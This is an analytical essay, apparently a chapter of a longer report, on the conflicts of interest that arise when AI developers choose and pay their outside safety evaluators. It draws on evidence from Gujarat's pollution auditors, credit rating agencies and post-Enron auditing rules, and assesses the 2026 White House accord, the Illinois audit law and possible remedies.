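Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Evaluators would depend less on such encouragement if they could interview staff of their choice without a manager present, and see a complete index of tests and incidents before deciding which records to request. A company could still hide something by leaving it out of the index, but it would have to do so deliberately, and an employee who knew could tell the evaluators in a private interview.

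## Who chooses and pays outside evaluators

Even with private interviews and a complete index of records, outside evaluators would depend on the developer if it chose them, paid them and could drop them. An outside evaluator who reports something unwelcome may lose a client, much as an employee may lose a job. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so one client can provide a large part of an evaluator's income.

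Suppose an evaluation company earns equal fees from four developers, and one drops it after a harsh report. The company loses a quarter of its revenue and may have to dismiss staff. The other three developers have also read the report and could switch to an evaluator with a gentler reputation. Because developers choose their evaluator each year, evaluators have a reason to report favourably even if no developer asks them to.

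Nobody has measured how much this affects evaluations of AI, but there is good evidence from pollution control and finance.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most convincing evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors because government inspections were not controlling pollution well enough. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in wastewater and smoke, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

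Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years and could lose it for false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

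Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different system, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly put about half of the 473 eligible factories in two regions under new rules.

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
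3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges re-check some of these factories too, to compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

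Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. They also placed 73% of factories just below that limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the pool paid them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. Some dishonesty remained. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of factories as just below the particle limit, while re-checks found 14% there.

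Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The improvement came mainly from cleaner waste water at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit but usually imposed them when pollution was more than ten times the limit, so the worst polluters risked the most from an honest report. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

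Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, pooled payment, re-checks or the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every factory under the new rules.

The parts also arguably depend on each other. Paying auditors from a pool does little if factories can still choose a lenient one. An assigned auditor who earns too little to take samples will still make up numbers, and re-checks are a weak threat if auditors win their next contract by being known as lenient. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

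### When borrowers began paying for their ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While investors still paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P started charging the issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

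S&P's ratings rose by only about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. But they rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The old ratings may have been too harsh, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the new ones were wrong. An honest correction, however, would probably have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

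The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the system in which bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. It argues that this system produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that bonds with lower ratings did default more often, even in the troubled mortgage markets of the 2008 crisis. This evidence supports the order of the ratings, but an agency could rate every bond one step too high and still put them in the right order. Similarly, a safety evaluator who consistently underrates risk could correctly identify the most dangerous of five models and still call it safe enough to release.

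Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors tend to issue ratings that suit those investors. Scrutiny from knowledgeable investors in the rated company reduced the bias.

Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams of employees at one rating agency, both of which judged complex securities built from bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team.

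### The rules for auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. A strict audit could therefore have cost Andersen this other income as well as the audit fee.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the board's audit committee, rather than the executives, now does this. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so no single company can cut off its money.

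Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* concluded, more than a decade after the law, that the restrictions on consulting seemed to be working. But the oversight board found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board often picks risky audits to inspect, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, inspectors found serious gaps in the work of firms that had licences, published standards and decades of experience.

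### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to hire outside evaluators. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A developer should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts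 on them.

The fourth layer could help employees as well as outsiders, because it gives both a way to get their findings to the board. But the accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on December 3, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
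| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The commitment sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hires an auditor on December 31 will have met it even if the auditor reports nothing for a year. The commitment on board committees is worded more weakly. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January. The committee may have no outside findings to discuss by then, since METR's first large assessment at Anthropic took more than 11 weeks.

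The arrangement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the companies being examined will help write them.

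Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a more basic gap in the accord, which calls for independent assessment without defining independence or specifying who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls and still meet the same commitment as one that hired a demanding evaluator. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of the assessors' work.

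Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business and keep out newer competitors. But the gap Desai points out is real, and the proposals would also subject Schellman to more scrutiny. The suggestion that accreditation helps verify impartiality is more doubtful, because Gujarat's auditors held certificates from the regulator while they were inventing readings.

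### Illinois and its compulsory audits

Illinois has gone further than the White House by making outside audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law goes beyond those in California and New York by requiring an independent auditor. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

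The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, which include writing, publishing and following a safety framework. The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

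The auditor gets access to all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may provide the materials only at its own offices and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe significant departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest. It must also cover how much authority the senior people responsible for those controls have, so an auditor could report that a head of safety had no real power.

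The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions much like those California allows. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

This is much better than the accord, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. The ban on fees that depend on the result covers only this year's payment, so an auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract over a harsh report. The law also doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest". If it doesn't, an auditor could have the same conflict that Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

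The audit clause has no deadline for finishing the audit either, and the 30 days start only when the company receives the report. The audit also mainly checks compliance, so a developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it carefully could get a clean report on a dangerous model.

### How today's evaluators get their money

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI developers for its evaluations. In 2024 it secured about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. It accepts free model access and computing credits from developers, such as the $400,000 that OpenAI provided in credits for the Hugging Face investigation. METR can spend the credits only on using the developer's models, so they are less tempting than cash, but its work would be much harder without them.

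METR refuses fees but still depends on AI companies, because it can't study frontier models without access to them. Its team therefore worried about future invitations when it wrote about OpenAI. METR may also feel pressure from its donors. People who fund AI safety research tend to believe that advanced AI is dangerous, so an evaluator who kept reporting that everything was fine might find it harder to raise money. Investor-paid ratings can have the same problem. Nobody has shown that donor pressure has changed METR's findings.

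Apollo Research started with philanthropic grants in 2023 and also does paid work for developers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors some form of compensation, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result. These terms rule out paying for a favorable result, but OpenAI still decides whom to hire next time.

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so a developer can't threaten their budgets directly. The British government gave the AI Security Institute's forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023. The institute doesn't certify models as safe, and it leaves release decisions to the developers. This keeps it from becoming responsible for a launch, but a company can release a model regardless of what the institute finds.

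Government evaluators depend on politicians instead. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on American competitiveness. The British government has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, so it is a potential customer of the companies whose models it tests.

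| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it refuses or rules out | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Payment from developers for evaluations | Access, computing credits and donors |
| Apollo Research | Grants and paid work | Under OpenAI's terms, payment that depends on the result | Repeat business and access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Certifying a model as safe | Ministers and voluntary access |
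| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Fees from the companies it tests | The administration and voluntary access |

Conflicts of interest can also come from an evaluator's other business with the developer. Accenture, one of Anthropic's independent evaluators, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and help other businesses use it. Accenture may keep its evaluators separate from that work, but American rules would probably prevent an accounting firm from auditing a listed company with which it had such a close commercial relationship.

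### Comparing the remedies

There are at least six ways to make outside evaluators less dependent on developers. They deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The developer no longer pays its evaluator directly | It may still choose a lenient one |
| Random assignment | The developer can't choose | Few evaluators are qualified |
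| Licensing | Unqualified or dishonest evaluators can lose the right to work | A licence doesn't change who the client is |
| Rotation | Evaluators have less time to grow close to a developer | New evaluators have to learn complicated systems |
| Re-checking | A false or careless report is more likely to come to light | The second team needs the same access, and honest teams can disagree |
| Government inspectors on site | The developer can't dismiss them | They can face political pressure or grow too close to the company |

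Licensing and rotation are the easiest to introduce, but the evidence for them is weak. Gujarat had both when its auditors were falsely clearing 29% of readings. Licensing works only if someone catches false reports and revokes licences. Rotation ends a long relationship, but the departing auditor still wants other clients, who may prefer someone lenient. Rotation would also waste a lot of work at an AI developer, where evaluators can spend weeks learning how the internal tools and records fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning auditors for longer than a year may be better in complicated fields.

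Pooled fees and assignment work best together. Every large developer could pay a compulsory fee to a public body, which would choose an evaluator for each. With only two or three qualified groups, a random draw would add little, so the body could assign them itself. Developers could object only because of a security problem or conflict of interest. An assignment of perhaps three years would give evaluators time to learn the systems, and the developer could not end it early because of a bad report.

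Such a body would also need protection from the developers. If they controlled its board or could vote to lower the fee, they would together regain much of the power each had given up.

Re-checking is probably the most useful addition, but it would need to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If an evaluator distorts ten reports and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be re-checked. An AI evaluator may write only three major reports a year. Even if it distorted all three, the chance would be only 49%, and raising it to 89% would require re-checking more than half of the reports.

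The results would also be harder to interpret. Two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but two honest AI evaluators may get very different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. Paying them to agree, as Gujarat's bonus did, might encourage both to use the same standard tests and miss the same danger. It would be better to reward the second team for any serious problem it finds that the first team can reproduce. This would give the second team a reason to look hard and discourage it from exaggerating.

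On-site government inspectors would have the strongest position against a developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants. It gets most of its money from fees on the industry and limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant. Similar inspectors at an AI developer could see tests as they happened, and the company could not keep them from returning.

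But Gujarat introduced private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. During the audit experiment, the same researchers tested more frequent government inspections. They reported in 2018 that the extra visits barely reduced average pollution, partly because officials were already focusing on the worst polluters.

Inspectors can also have trouble with their own managers. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true. If Segarra's was, she was in much the same position as an evaluator employed by an AI developer, even though Goldman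 could not fire her.

Honest reports are also more likely to change a company's behaviour if ignoring them has consequences. In Gujarat the dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. Under the White House accord, an auditor's critical report goes to a board committee, and no public body can penalise the company for ignoring it. Better auditors would still give directors better information, but the developer would have less reason to change its behaviour than a factory in Gujarat had.

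### Are there enough competent evaluators?

A practical objection is that hardly anyone can do this work yet. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, which gives people roughly a year and a half to build the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The objection is serious because an evaluator has to understand model behaviour, dangerous biology or hacking, and how a company can mislead an outsider. Desai observes that technical evaluators and professional auditors usually have different parts of this knowledge, and that outside groups can rarely match what developers pay for it. If a requirement is rushed, firms that barely understand the models could write confident reports, which might be worse than no reports because boards and customers would believe them.

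Demand and decent pay can create more evaluators, but it takes time. When Gujarat's central pool offered pollution auditors fees that covered the cost of a proper audit, more certified auditors applied than the scheme needed. Those auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so finding enough AI evaluators would take longer. In the meantime, accounting firms could check whether a company followed its own procedures, while the few specialist groups concentrated on the models.

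A shortage can also make good evaluators harder to pressure. If only two groups can do a credible assessment, a developer that drops one after a harsh report has only one alternative, and outsiders will notice. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations, but point out that in the United States this has not been enough to keep reports reliable without regulation. The shortage is a good reason to delay random assignment until there are more evaluators, but a much weaker reason to let developers keep choosing and dismissing the few that exist.
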